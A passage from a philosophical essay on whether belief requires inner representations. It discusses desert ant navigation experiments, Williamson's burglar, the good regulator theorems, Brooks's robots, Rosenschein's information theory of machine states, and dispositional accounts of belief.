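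Bielecka and Miłkowski apply the same test to artificial neural networks. During training, an algorithm measures the gap between a network's output and the desired one, but they deny that this alone makes the network's states representations. After training, engineers often leave the network unchanged while people use it, and then it may not detect discrepancies at all. A network that kept updating itself would be a better candidate for having representations. But fixed weights don't settle the matter, because a coding agent can correct a mistake without any change to its weights when it runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line.

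### An ant that runs to where its nest should be

Researchers can measure this kind of error in the desert ant *Cataglyphis*, which forages alone, wandering in loops until it finds food, and then runs straight home. Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996) explain in *Visual Navigation in Insects* that the ant keeps a running estimate of the nest's distance and direction, known as the home vector, rather than remembering the path it took. It updates this estimate as it walks by combining the direction of each stretch, which it reads from the sky, with the distance covered.

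Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, trained ants in Tunisia to walk from their nest to a feeder at the end of a 15-metre channel. From inside, the ants could see the sky but not the landscape. The researchers then took ants from the feeder and released them one at a time, each with a biscuit crumb, on flat, featureless ground 70 metres to the south-west, so that the nest lay roughly north-east of them. The 21 ants ran almost due west, parallel to the channel, as if they were going home from the feeder. Their average heading was 273 degrees clockwise from north, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. On average they ran 11.1 metres before they began to search for the nest.

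That is short of 15 metres, but ants trained in channels usually stop early. In separate trials, ants ran an average of 6.9 metres after a 10-metre channel and 11.3 metres after a 15-metre one. So how far they run depends on how far they have walked.

Wehner and colleagues also describe ants caught after they had returned to the nest, when the home vector is zero. Released on open ground, these ants immediately search around the release point instead of running off in the old homeward direction. Two ants in the same surroundings can therefore behave quite differently because one came from the feeder and the other from the nest. Their present surroundings can't explain this difference, so something inside the ants must differ.

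A stored distance and direction are enough to explain the ants' westward run, and Wehner and colleagues see no need for a map. The run doesn't rule one out, since an ant with a map might wrongly place itself at the feeder. Mole (2014), in *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, defends a neural network model of the ant's navigation that uses about 5,000 simulated neurons. It has a column of 100 memory cells for each of 36 compass directions. While the ant heads in one direction, cells in the matching column switch on at random and stay on, so the number of active cells reflects the distance covered that way. By combining the columns, the model finds the direction of the starting point to within about 20 degrees, roughly as well as real ants do. It never explicitly represents where the ant is in its surroundings.

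Ants tested by Collett and colleagues seem to have stored the feeder's position and compared it with their own, rather than storing only an instruction to run a certain distance in a certain direction, which could not be accurate or inaccurate. On some trials, the researchers shortened the channel leading out from the nest and turned it by 38 degrees. When ants on their way to the feeder came out of the channel, they changed course and headed approximately for the place where the food had been. Ants following a fixed instruction would have kept going the wrong way.

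The home vector also fits a stricter definition of representation well. Piccinini and Hetherington, in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, require a system of inner states whose structure corresponds to that of its target. The states must carry information about the target, respond to signals from it, and be able to guide action because of these features. Some of them must also be able to decouple from the target, as a memory does. This has plainly happened in the displaced ant, whose vector still gives the way home from the feeder after somebody has carried the ant elsewhere.

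Biologists have begun to investigate the vehicle too. Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues (2022), in *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, chilled ants until they were immobile and tested them after they recovered. In her commentary *Insect navigation*, Hempel de Ibarra reports that ants cooled for 30 minutes set off in the correct direction but stopped too soon. The researchers propose that the memory records distances along several compass axes, and that cooling shrinks them all in the same proportion. If an ant has stored 9 metres west and 12 metres north, it should run 15 metres. If cooling reduces both figures by a third, it will run only 10 metres, in the same direction. The result also suggests that the memory does not depend on neurons that keep one another firing, since cooling interrupts that activity. This counts against the persistent firing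 in Mole's example, but not against his point that an ant can get home without a map.

It is less clear whether ants can detect their errors. The displaced ant starts searching when it fails to find its nest, but it may just be doing what it does at the end of any unsuccessful run. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* describes ants of another species that corrected their course. Researchers moved them 50 centimetres sideways from a feeder that was only 125 centimetres from the nest. The ants first headed in the direction that would have led them home from the feeder, but after about half a metre they curved towards the nest.

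*Cataglyphis* can also adjust over several days. Collett and colleagues built a circuit in which ants walked out north-east along one channel, were carried south by the experimenters, and walked home north-west along another. An ant that has gone out to the north-east normally runs back south-west. After training, 57 ants taken from the feeder ran on average almost due west, between their normal direction and that of the return channel. Collett and colleagues propose that the ants recalibrate at places they recognise by sight or smell, such as the nest, where the vector ought to match their actual position. If so, ants check one source of information against another, which is close to what Bielecka and Miłkowski require of a controller with two gauges.

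The ant is therefore a better example than Bob of a mistaken representation. But its home vector may do little except steer it, and so may never serve as a premise in reasoning, which makes the ant a weaker example of *belief*.

### What Alice's waiting requires

Hunter can reply to the argument about Alice by describing her without representations, as waiting in light of a possibility, the bus's coming, that does not obtain. He can rewrite step 2 in terms of her being right about her situation instead of representing it. The five steps work just as well, but they then show only that Alice is wrong, which he never denied. This reply does not affect the argument from learning, because Hunter accepts that neuroscientists may find representations in people's heads.

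But the bus isn't coming, so it can't explain why Alice is at the stop. Hunter must say that she is there because she *believes* it is coming, and he still hasn't explained how she differs from a neighbour who read about the cancellation and stayed at home.

Perhaps facts about past buses can explain why Alice waits. The bus came at 9:05 until the day before, so what she remembers is true, and only her expectation for today is false. Butterfill's Teleologist could say that she waits because waiting there has got her to campus before. This is also a reply to the argument about Alice, since it makes sense of her waiting by citing only truths.

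*From the agent's point of view* (Phillips, 2021) describes a case that shows why the past buses alone do not explain Alice's waiting. A birdwatcher stares into a tree because he hears the song of a golden oriole, but the song is coming from a loudspeaker. The sound explains why he is looking only because it makes him think there is an oriole, since he has no interest in loudspeakers. Similarly, the past buses explain Alice's waiting only because they left her expecting another. The same buses are part of her neighbour's past, but he is not at the stop. The displaced ant's outward journey also explains its westward run only through what the ant has retained. Something must connect the past to what Alice does now, although this argument does not establish whether it is a representation or a habit.

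Dispositionalists and interpretationists object to a later step in the argument. They agree with Bielecka and Miłkowski that Alice has a false belief, but they deny that having one requires an inner vehicle. The argument from learning was meant to show that it does.

Their response is strongest against interpretationists, who traditionally make sense of people by ascribing mostly true beliefs to them. Bielecka and Miłkowski point out that Dennett admitted that cognitive mistakes leave a gap in such interpretations. They also observe that solitary animals learn from their errors with no one around to interpret them. But an interpretationist can answer that Alice looks more rational once we ascribe one false belief to her, and Bielecka and Miłkowski agree that she does. They also concede that they have no general argument against philosophers who treat ascriptions of rationality and learning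 as merely useful.

The case is less of a problem for dispositionalists. They believe that Alice's mistake and recovery are real, and they can describe the recovery as a change in her dispositions, whatever in her brain causes it.

### The burglar who keeps looking

Alice doesn't know that a bus is coming, because none is, yet she waits just as she would if she did know. This suggests that belief explains what people do and that knowledge adds nothing to the explanation. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge can add something. In his example, a burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although he is more likely to be discovered the longer he stays. Williamson explains this by saying that the burglar knew, when he went in, that there was a diamond in the house.

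Williamson thought it would be a worse explanation to say that the burglar had a true belief that there was a diamond in the house than to say that he knew it. Suppose someone had told him that the diamond was under the bed when it was in a drawer. His belief that there was a diamond in the house would have been true, but he would probably have given up after looking under the bed. Someone who knows that the diamond is in the house has not relied on a falsehood of this kind, so he is more likely to carry on.

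Kipper (2018), in *Acting on true belief*, answers that a better explanation mentions only beliefs. The burglar believed that there was a diamond in the house when he entered, and he went on believing it all night. According to Logins, in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, Kipper compares the two explanations by how strongly each state correlates with a night-long search. Lasting belief correlates more strongly than initial knowledge, since a burglar who starts with knowledge may later change his mind. It even correlates more strongly than lasting knowledge, because if the owner slips out with the diamond at midnight, the burglar no longer knows that it is in the house but goes on searching.

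Logins objects that correlation is not causation. If he takes a walk after lunch, he digests his food for as long as he walks, but digestion doesn't make him walk. Williamson had asked which features of the situation *at the start* led to the long search. Logins argues that by Kipper's measure, no initial state could be the best explanation, not even an initial belief or intention.

The complaint about the measure is reasonable, but the comparison with digestion is unfair to Kipper because a night's ransacking consists of many separate acts. The burglar opens the wardrobe at five past two because he already believed at two o'clock that there was a diamond in the house, and he would have left if he had stopped believing it.

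Kipper concedes that knowledge explains more if we may cite only facts from before the search began. Both explanations can then be right, because the burglar's belief explains why he is still searching at any given hour, while his having known at the start helps explain why the belief lasted. Steglich-Petersen (2010) draws a similar distinction in *Williamson on Knowledge, Action, and Causation*, accepting that some explanations of action get their explanatory power from knowledge but denying that Williamson has shown knowledge itself to be a cause.

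The burglar's grounds may matter more than his knowledge. Logins discusses a variation by Bernard Molyneux in which someone removes the diamond just before the burglar arrives. Like Alice, the burglar then has a false but well-founded belief, and he will search all night. Logins replies that knowledge can explain some searches without explaining every similar one. That is true, but if good grounds keep this burglar searching when there is no diamond, they could presumably do the same when there is one. Williamson answers that any substitute for knowledge will differ from it in some cases, and that we can then adjust the story so that the difference affects what the burglar does. He admits that this strategy for dealing with rival proposals is not a proof.

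If Williamson is right, the burglar's persistence is explained partly by something outside him, because whether he knows the diamond is in the house depends partly on where the diamond is. A neuroscientist who examined his brain as he entered could not tell him apart from the burglar whose diamond had just been removed from the house. She might find a state the two share, and that state would help explain why both are still searching at dawn.

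## A thermostat and a robot with no stored map

A desert ant gets home because it has kept a record of its outward journey. A thermostat can control a room's temperature with perhaps little more than a sensor and a switch. Some theorists have thought that anything that controls its surroundings well must have a model of them. If they were right, representationalists could quickly argue that people and animals have such models, since both control many things around them. Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They took their theorem to show that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

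### What Conant and Ashby proved

A regulator, in Conant and Ashby's sense, counteracts disturbances so that things turn out well. One of their examples is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind vary, and something in the hunter's brain has to compensate for these differences for the shot to hit. They measure success by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulators make the entropy as low as possible.

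According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators responds to each state of the system in just one way. Suppose a controller that heats a house sometimes uses a high setting on frosty mornings and sometimes a low one, and that these lead to different indoor temperatures. Then it can't be one of the best, because it could make one of those temperatures more frequent at the expense of the other, and Conant and Ashby show that this can always lower the entropy. So whatever the best controller does on frosty mornings must lead to the same temperature. It might still choose at random between a gas heater and an electric one that warm the house equally, but it would do just as well using the gas heater every time. If it has only one response to each kind of weather, its behaviour is a function of the weather, and that function is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

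They admit that a regulator like the one with the coin is equally successful without being a model, but they call such regulators "unnecessarily complex". Their title is therefore false as it stands, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

A more worrying problem is how little "model" means here. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, a controller that does nothing can be the best one. It responds to all weather in the same way, so its behaviour is trivially a function of the weather, and it counts as a model of the weather even though it carries no information about it. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a hunter who missed every bird in exactly the same way would score as highly as one who hit them all.

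The theorem also concerns only what a regulator does. Its proof doesn't require an inner state that stands for the weather and could be wrong about it. So the theorem shows that the brain must form models only in the undisputed sense that what the brain does depends reliably on what it faces.

### A governor and a robot that explores

Bielecka and Miłkowski deny that Watt's governor represents the speed of the steam engine it regulates. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows under a heavier load, the arms drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among philosophers in 1995. According to the psychologist Tonneau, van Gelder proposed that the governor has no representations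 and that thinking is more like what it does than what a digital computer does.

A computer could do the governor's job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, and working out how far to turn the valve. The governor has no such separate stages, because the engine moves the arms while the arms adjust the engine. Still, the height of the arms rises with the speed and sets the valve, so it seems to stand in for the speed. It can even go wrong, in a sense, because if rust holds the arms down, too much steam gets in. But the governor has nothing to check the arms against, and the arms cannot hold on to a speed the engine no longer has, whereas the ant holds on to a direction after someone has moved it. Two engineers could agree about these facts and still disagree about whether the height of the arms is a representation, so the governor is a poor case for deciding whether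 thinking requires one.

Rodney Brooks's robots are a better case because they do more. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes a series of them that moved around ordinary offices without supervision. The usual design at the time had one unit build a model of the room from sensor readings, another use the model to plan a route, and a third carry out the plan. Brooks instead divided his robots by activity. Each activity had its own connections to the sensors and motors, and all the activities ran in parallel.

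An early robot of this kind, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control. The lowest layer treated each echo as a push away from the object that caused it, stronger the closer the object was, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurry away. The second layer chose a new random heading about every ten seconds. Allen followed this heading except when the pushes diverted it, so it wandered about without hitting things. The third layer looked for distant places and headed for them, overriding the random headings. If the lowest layer steered Allen around a chair, the third layer kept track of the detour and corrected for it. No layer stored a map of the room, so if someone moved the chair, Allen had nothing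 to update and would avoid the chair wherever it now was.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, explains how such a robot can seem to choose between goals even though no part of it compares them. The designer builds the priorities into the wiring. When something looms up, the part that stops the robot overrides the part driving it forward. A robot that collects drink cans might start moving its hand as soon as the scene in front of it stops moving and its camera detects a streak of red. Kirsh sums up the approach as the idea that "representation can be exchanged for control".

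Allen may still have had representations. Kirsh points out that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with things in the environment, so if varying together is enough for representation, Brooks accepts representations too. Allen's top layer also kept a heading and corrected it for detours, which is similar to the ant's home vector. Kirsh takes Brooks to be rejecting only symbols that can be combined into larger ones whose meaning depends on the meanings of their parts. Vera and Simon think even this narrower claim goes too far, and argue that the systems usually cited as examples of this approach are "thoroughly symbolic (and representational)". Brooks later complained that people criticised him for "advocating absolutely no representation", a remark quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. So Allen is good evidence that a robot can get around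 an office without a stored map, but not that it can do so without any inner stand-ins.

### What a machine's state carries

Engineers who build such robots still need to describe what information the robot has. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, set out the usual approach, on which a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence expressing that fact, or if its logic can derive such a sentence from others it encodes. This is close to the distinction between stored and tacit belief. He proposed looking instead at how the machine's states correlate with the states of its environment. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, used this idea to define a machine's knowledge. A machine state carries the information that *p* if *p* holds in every state of the environment compatible with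 that machine state. If a robot has a bumper switch that closes only when the robot is touching something, the closed switch carries the information that the robot is touching something, even if the robot's memory contains no sentence expressing this.

*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling 1990) includes a more exact version by Rosenschein. He starts from all the histories that the machine and its surroundings could have, given the laws of nature and the way the machine works. Let *a* be a location in the machine, such as a register in its memory, and let *v* be a value it can have. Then M_a(*v*) is the set of all moments, in any of these histories, at which *a* has the value *v*. When *a* has the value *v*, it carries the information that *p* if *p* is true at every moment in that set.

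In Rosenschein's example, a register records Fred's age as a number, with a marker that shows whether the number is valid. If the marker is 1 and the number is 14, the register carries the information that Fred is at least 14. If the marker is 0, the register carries no information about him, whatever the number is. When two such registers are valid, the machine can combine them by keeping the larger number. If people can vote from the age of 18, the designer can connect the register to a light that comes on when the marker is 1 and the number is at least 18. The light then carries the information that Fred can vote, although the machine contains no sentence about voting and draws no inference. The designer, or a program that the designer ran beforehand, has already done the reasoning. This makes the theory appealing in practice, since a robot that has to prove theorems while it moves may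 react too late.

Under this definition, a machine "knows" everything that follows logically from what it knows. If Fred is at least 14 at every moment compatible with the register, he is also at least 13 at each of those moments, and at least 12, and so on. Rosenschein sees no difficulty in this, because the machine doesn't have to store the consequences separately. That would also account for the adults who believe that 1,003 is greater than 7 without ever having thought about it. But the definition also implies that every state of every machine carries the information that 17 times 59 is 1,003, along with the rest of arithmetic, because arithmetic is true at every moment of every history.

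Philosophers call this logical omniscience. The machine also always knows what it does not know. A register carries the same information whenever it has a given value, so if that value leaves open whether Fred can vote, the register also carries the information that it leaves this open. Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out that their definition satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge in which both results hold, even though the machine stores no formulas.

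Logical omniscience matters because we use beliefs to explain what agents do. Suppose a bank's computer stores a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes, and the bank always uses the smaller prime as the combination to its safe. Only one combination is compatible with the stored number, so the computer's memory carries the information about what the combination is. But a robot connected to this computer can't open the safe until something finds the prime. If we said the robot already knew the combination, we would wrongly expect it to be able to open the safe.

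Rosenschein's theory can describe this difference. He defines a translation from the way one location in a machine encodes information to the way another does, and notes that the difficulty of computing it depends greatly on the encoding. In the worst case, a circuit that did it in a fixed time would need exponentially many components. So to explain why the robot can't open the safe, we have to say what information its state carries, what form that information is in, and what the rest of the machine can do with it. The form belongs to what Egan calls the vehicle, so representationalists get some support from a theory that was meant to do without stored sentences.

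The definition is also unsuitable as an account of belief because it leaves no room for error. Any information a state carries is true, so nothing in such a machine corresponds to Alice's belief that the bus is coming. If the bumper switch can jam shut, it can be closed when the robot is touching nothing, so the closed switch never carried the information that the robot was touching something. Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a probabilistic version, which does not require a perfect connection between machine and world. This version raises a new problem, because something highly probable given the state of one part of the machine may be highly improbable given the states of the other parts.

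### What the thermostat believes

Virgo and colleagues allow for error and prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator, not just the simplest of the best ones. They ask what beliefs an outside observer could consistently attribute to a machine.

The owner of a room wants it to stay at 19, 20 or 21 degrees. In each time step, the temperature rises by one degree if the heating is on and falls by one degree if it is off. The thermostat starts heating when its sensor reads 19, stops when it reads 21, and otherwise stays as it is. In each step it first heats or does not heat, then reads the new temperature, and then changes its state if necessary.

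| Thermostat and room now | New reading | Thermostat and room next |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, 19 | 20 | Heating, 20 |
| Heating, 20 | 21 | Off, 21 |
| Off, 21 | 20 | Off, 20 |
| Off, 20 | 19 | Heating, 19 |

Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to the best regulators by their measure, and this thermostat isn't one of them. A thermostat that also heated at 20 would do better, because it would alternate between 20 and 21 instead of passing through three temperatures. Virgo and colleagues require only that a regulator keep the system within the *good set*, the combinations of machine state and environment state that the observer counts as success. The good set here has six combinations, because the thermostat can be heating or off at each of the three temperatures.

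Whether the system stays in the good set depends on where it starts. If the thermostat is heating when the room is at 21, the temperature rises to 22. If it is off at 19, the temperature falls to 18. The four combinations in the table lead only to one another, so they form a *regulating set*, which is a non-empty subset of the good set that the system never leaves once inside it. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if it has a regulating set.

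The regulating set pairs "heating" with 19 and 20, and "off" with 20 and 21. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the temperature is 19 or 20 when it is heating, and 20 or 21 when it is off. Such beliefs rule possibilities in or out without assigning them probabilities.

The beliefs that the observer assigns to the thermostat have to change as a sensible person's would. A woman who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees and turns on the heating expects it to reach 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 20, she can conclude that it is exactly 20. The thermostat, given the same reading, keeps heating, and the observer takes it to believe that the temperature is 19 or 20. This belief is vaguer than the woman's, but it includes the temperature she arrived at. Virgo and colleagues let an agent forget things in this way, as long as its new belief never excludes a possibility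 that a perfect reasoner would leave open. If the sensor reads 21 instead, the woman concludes that it is 21. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, that the temperature is 20 or 21, also meets this condition.

An assignment that passes for every state of the machine and every reading is a *consistent belief map*. Let ψ(*x*) be the set of environment states that the observer takes the machine to regard as possible when it is in state *x*. Suppose the machine then acts, receives a reading and moves to state *x*′. Then ψ(*x*′) must include every environment state that a perfect reasoner would regard as possible, starting from ψ(*x*) and knowing the action and the reading.

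The observer attributes goals to the machine with a *normative map*, which assigns to each state of the machine the environment states that would satisfy it. Our thermostat would be satisfied with 19, 20 or 21 in both of its states. The thermostat regulates well from its own point of view, as the observer describes it, if its beliefs always guarantee that its goal is met and at least one of its states has a belief that leaves some possibility open.

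Virgo and colleagues prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. An agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if it regulates well from its own point of view, with its goals read off the good set and its beliefs read off the regulating set. The proof matches the conditions one by one:

- The system never leaves the regulating set exactly when the beliefs update consistently, since both mean that every environment state the agent regards as possible leads to one that it will still regard as possible in the next step.
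- The regulating set lies within the good set exactly when each belief guarantees that the goal is met.
- The regulating set has a member exactly when some state of the agent comes with a belief that is not contradictory.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition gives the same result here. If the thermostat and the room always start in the regulating set, "heating" occurs only at 19 or 20 degrees, so it carries the information that the temperature is one of the two. The thermostat's state also carries a little information about the past. At 20 degrees, it is heating if the room was last at 19 and off if the room was last at 21, just as two ants released at the same place may behave differently because of where they have been.

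### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues recognise that their theorem applies to a doorstop. Suppose it holds a door open in any wind short of a gale. Because the doorstop has only one state, an observer has to attribute a single belief to it, perhaps that the door is open and no gale is coming. This belief can be complicated, but it never changes, whatever happens to the door. Virgo and colleagues call such an interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. At the other extreme, the beliefs attributed to a detective would change as she questioned witnesses and ruled out suspects.

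Since an observer can attribute beliefs to every successful regulator, the fact that someone can attribute them to a machine is hardly evidence that it has any. How far the attributed beliefs vary with the machine's state would be better evidence. The doorstop is attributed one belief and the thermostat two. Virgo and colleagues offer no measure of this variation, and think there is much more to say about what makes an interpretation nontrivial. Counting beliefs can't be enough. With a finer sensor and a heater with a thousand settings, a thermostat could have a thousand different beliefs, but all of them would be about the temperature of one room and would affect only the heater. The detective's beliefs, by contrast, inform one another, since she can infer something about the gardener from a locked window only because of what she already knows about the keys.

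The thermostat's beliefs also depend heavily on the observer. An observer who tolerates 18 or 22 degrees can choose a larger regulating set, which adds heating at 18 and being off at 22, and then say that the thermostat, when heating, believes it is 18, 19 or 20 degrees. Neither observer is mistaken, because the machine does not determine what counts as success. The environment need not be the real one either. If the same thermostat would keep a fish tank at the right temperature, an observer can attribute to it beliefs about a fish tank it has never been near. By contrast, far fewer worlds would fit a detective who has spent a week on a case.

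This freedom lets an observer attribute error to the thermostat. If the sensor jams at 20 while the thermostat is heating, and the room climbs to 30, an observer who still interprets the thermostat as if the sensor worked can say that it falsely believes the temperature is 19 or 20. Another can say that it is broken, without mentioning belief. Nothing the thermostat does next favours the first description. Alice will check her phone when the bus fails to come, but the thermostat has no second gauge and will keep heating.

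The theorem also has the odd consequence that the thermostat never believes the room is too cold. The theorem requires beliefs that guarantee the goal is already met, so when the thermostat starts heating at 19, it believes its goal is met. This differs from the everyday explanation that it turned the heating on because it "thought" the room was cold. People often act because they think their goal is not yet met. Alice waits for the bus because she is not yet on campus, and the burglar searches because he hasn't found the diamond. The theorem describes agents that keep things as they should be. For agents that try to change things, it explains little, and a separate theorem about agents that can reach many goals is more informative.

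Virgo and colleagues present their work as part of an attempt to make Dennett's ideas mathematically exact. But for interpretationists such as Dennett, attributing beliefs to a system must also help predict what it does. Attributing beliefs to a doorstop doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, and anyone who knows that the thermostat switches on at 19 and off at 21 already knows everything it will do. A plant that keeps itself alive is also a good regulator, so the theorem can't provide the test that Hunter lacks for telling his cat from a plant.

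### Making tea for people in another room

The thermostat, the governor and, for the most part, Allen respond to things that are affecting them now. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that such examples show little about thinking in general. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or properties too abstract to be identified by any physical feature. A robot can use echoes to avoid a chair, but not to prepare for next week's visitors, and the valuable objects in a house don't share an appearance that a camera could detect. Clark and Toribio thought that a system needs something inside it to stand in for such things in order to deal with them.

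Kirsh had already made a similar case against Brooks. He grants that perception can control a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour, and he uses jigsaw puzzles to explain when it can. If a player can't tell which of five pieces belongs in a gap, she can try one and learn from how it fails to fit what to look for in the others. She doesn't need to plan ahead, because a piece in the right place never gets in the way of another. Perception is enough when the world supplies the necessary cues and no move that looks good now leads to a dead end later.

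Much of what people do doesn't meet these conditions. They have to predict what others will do and take precautions against dangers they can't yet see. They follow recipes and take advice, which often describe a situation from no particular point of view. They work out how much paper they need to wrap a parcel. Kirsh adds creative activities such as conversation and music, which no stimulus dictates. Even making tea meets the conditions only in part. Someone can pour and stir guided by her senses, but to put out the right number of cups she has to keep in mind how many people are waiting in another room, and to load the tray sensibly she has to think about the way to the parlour.

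According to Kirsh, Brooks's challenge is that 97 per cent of human activity might need no concepts. One of Brooks's reasons was that reasoning is too slow for the real world. Kirsh replies that people composing a sentence choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, and that this must involve some kind of conceptual representation, though how the brain manages it is a mystery. His example shows that using concepts need not be slow, but not how often people use them, which neither he nor Brooks has a way of measuring.

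Kirsh's examples show that an agent must often retain something from the past, since its present surroundings don't determine what it should do, but they don't show that what it retains must be a concept. The ant deals with an absent nest using a distance and a direction, and Kirsh admits that simple machines like those Brooks used can encode information about the future in their states if that future is simple enough.

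Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, doubt that thinking about absent and abstract things can settle the dispute. They argue that whether such thinking requires representations depends on whether more basic kinds of cognition do. If a habit, without any representation, is enough to explain how a child avoids a hot stove in front of her, it is hard to see why a more elaborate habit could not explain how she avoids the kitchen when the stove is out of sight. But if she already needs a representation to avoid the stove in front of her, we don't need the case of the absent stove to show that cognition involves representations.

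They are right that absence alone doesn't decide the matter, but one of Kirsh's examples is harder to explain by habits. A woman hears that a friend has broken his legs in a car accident. She then expects to see him on crutches, so she can recognise him from a distance even though he looks and moves differently. The same news may lead her to offer him a lift or book a table on the ground floor. An engineer could give a robot a separate trigger for each response, but only for the responses the engineer had thought of. The woman needed to hear the news only once, and she can combine it with what she knows about stairs and restaurants in situations nobody foresaw. The simplest explanation is that she has stored it in a form that many of her activities can draw on. Schwitzgebel's point about extraverts applies here too, so a dispositionalist can accept this explanation.

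## An alien and a lookup table: the dispositional account and its hardest cases

A dispositionalist says that the woman who heard about her friend's broken legs believes the news because she is now disposed to act in certain ways, such as looking out for a man on crutches and booking a table on the ground floor. But people who share a belief can have quite different dispositions. Someone who hated the man might hear the same news and book a table upstairs, so a dispositionalist has to say what the two believers have in common.

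### Belief and desire as a pair

Robert Stalnaker's solution in *Inquiry* was to define belief and desire together. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote both definitions, which come to this:

- A person desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make P true, supposing that her beliefs, whatever they are, were true.
- She believes that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires, whatever they are, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true.

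The friend wants the man to have an easy evening, and the enemy wants him to have a hard one. What they have in common is that each books a table that would suit their own desires if the man were on crutches.

Each definition mentions the other state, so we can't apply either of them first. But we may be able to work out both states together, as we can with the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4. Neither equation fixes a number by itself, but together they give x = 7 and y = 3. This requires a person's dispositions to place enough constraints on her beliefs and desires. One action places very few. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect fierce sun and want shade. Watching her on other days would narrow the possibilities, but never to one, because we could always suppose that all she wants is to move exactly as she does. Her actions would then satisfy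 her desires whatever the world was like, so we could credit her with any beliefs.

Stalnaker's account of belief also has a backward-looking side, which concerns what a person's states indicate about the world. If dark clouds put her into a certain state and clear skies don't, we have reason to think the state is an expectation of rain. The awkward interpreter has no explanation for why her movements depend on the clouds in this way.

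Stalnaker's definitions, though, imply that every agent believes all mathematical truths, just as Rosenschein's definition implies that every machine knows them. Even the pupil who thinks that 17 times 59 is 1,013 would count as believing that it is 1,003.

### Joe's beer

The circularity matters most to someone who wants to define belief without mentioning any other mental state. Schwitzgebel (2002) does not attempt this in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*. He asks when we can properly say that a person believes something, and his answer refers to her other beliefs, her desires and her experiences.

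Suppose Joe believes that there is beer in his fridge. People associate this belief with a cluster of dispositions, which Schwitzgebel calls its stereotype. Some are behavioural, such as offering a thirsty guest a beer or going to the fridge when he wants one himself. Others are phenomenal, which means they involve conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty. The rest are cognitive and involve entering further mental states, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Believing that there is beer in the fridge is just matching this stereotype closely enough, in the respects that matter to whoever is describing Joe. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inward assent to the words "there's beer in my fridge" wouldn't be enough if Joe had misunderstood them.

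Some failures to match the stereotype don't count against the belief. Joe may be too stingy to offer his guest a beer, or may keep quiet because speaking would set off a bomb. These are excuses, and once the guest leaves or someone defuses the bomb, Joe will behave like any other believer. But if he understands the question, has no wish to lie, and still says there is no beer, that does count against the belief, because we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel thinks that no rule separates good excuses from bad ones, and that telling them apart takes the same kind of practised judgement that scientific generalisations depend on.

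Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and hopes about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Accounts based on behaviour alone cannot count them as believers, but Schwitzgebel can, because they have the right experiences and draw the right conclusions, and their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour.

Excuses also fit his comparison of beliefs with personality traits such as extraversion. A hot-tempered man may keep quiet in front of a judge and still be hot-tempered, just as Joe may keep quiet about his beer and still have his belief about it.

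### The alien and the dungarees

Schwitzgebel has since named the general idea superficialism. *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defines it as the view that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface. These include what a person does and experiences, what she would do and experience, and any cognitive states that we can ultimately explain in terms of behaviour and experience. The wiring of her brain lies below the surface.

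Schwitzgebel's main example is an alien that comes across an advertisement for plaid dungarees while snooping on our internet. It recoils in horror and exclaims in its own language. It wouldn't buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone, human or alien, who wears them by choice. It feels and reasons like a person who finds them hideous, but its insides are as different from ours as they could be. Schwitzgebel expects most of us to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Conversely, he thinks we would say that a creature lacked the belief if it had no tendency to avoid the dungarees, dislike them or agree with people who did, even if its insides were as similar to ours as possible.

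The alien shows that believers need not share our wiring, but not that they can do without representations. A representationalist can say that the alien represents dungarees in some medium of its own, just as machines built very differently can all add. To challenge the representationalist, Schwitzgebel would need an alien in which nothing represents dungarees, and it is hard to be confident that such a creature could have all the same reactions.

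His second defence is practical. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan has all the same dispositions but a different architecture, so we have to say he "schmelieves" it. We care what our friends believe because we care what they will do, feel and conclude, so anyone buying either of them a birthday present would want a word for what they share. That word would soon become the useful one, and Schwitzgebel thinks it means what we meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

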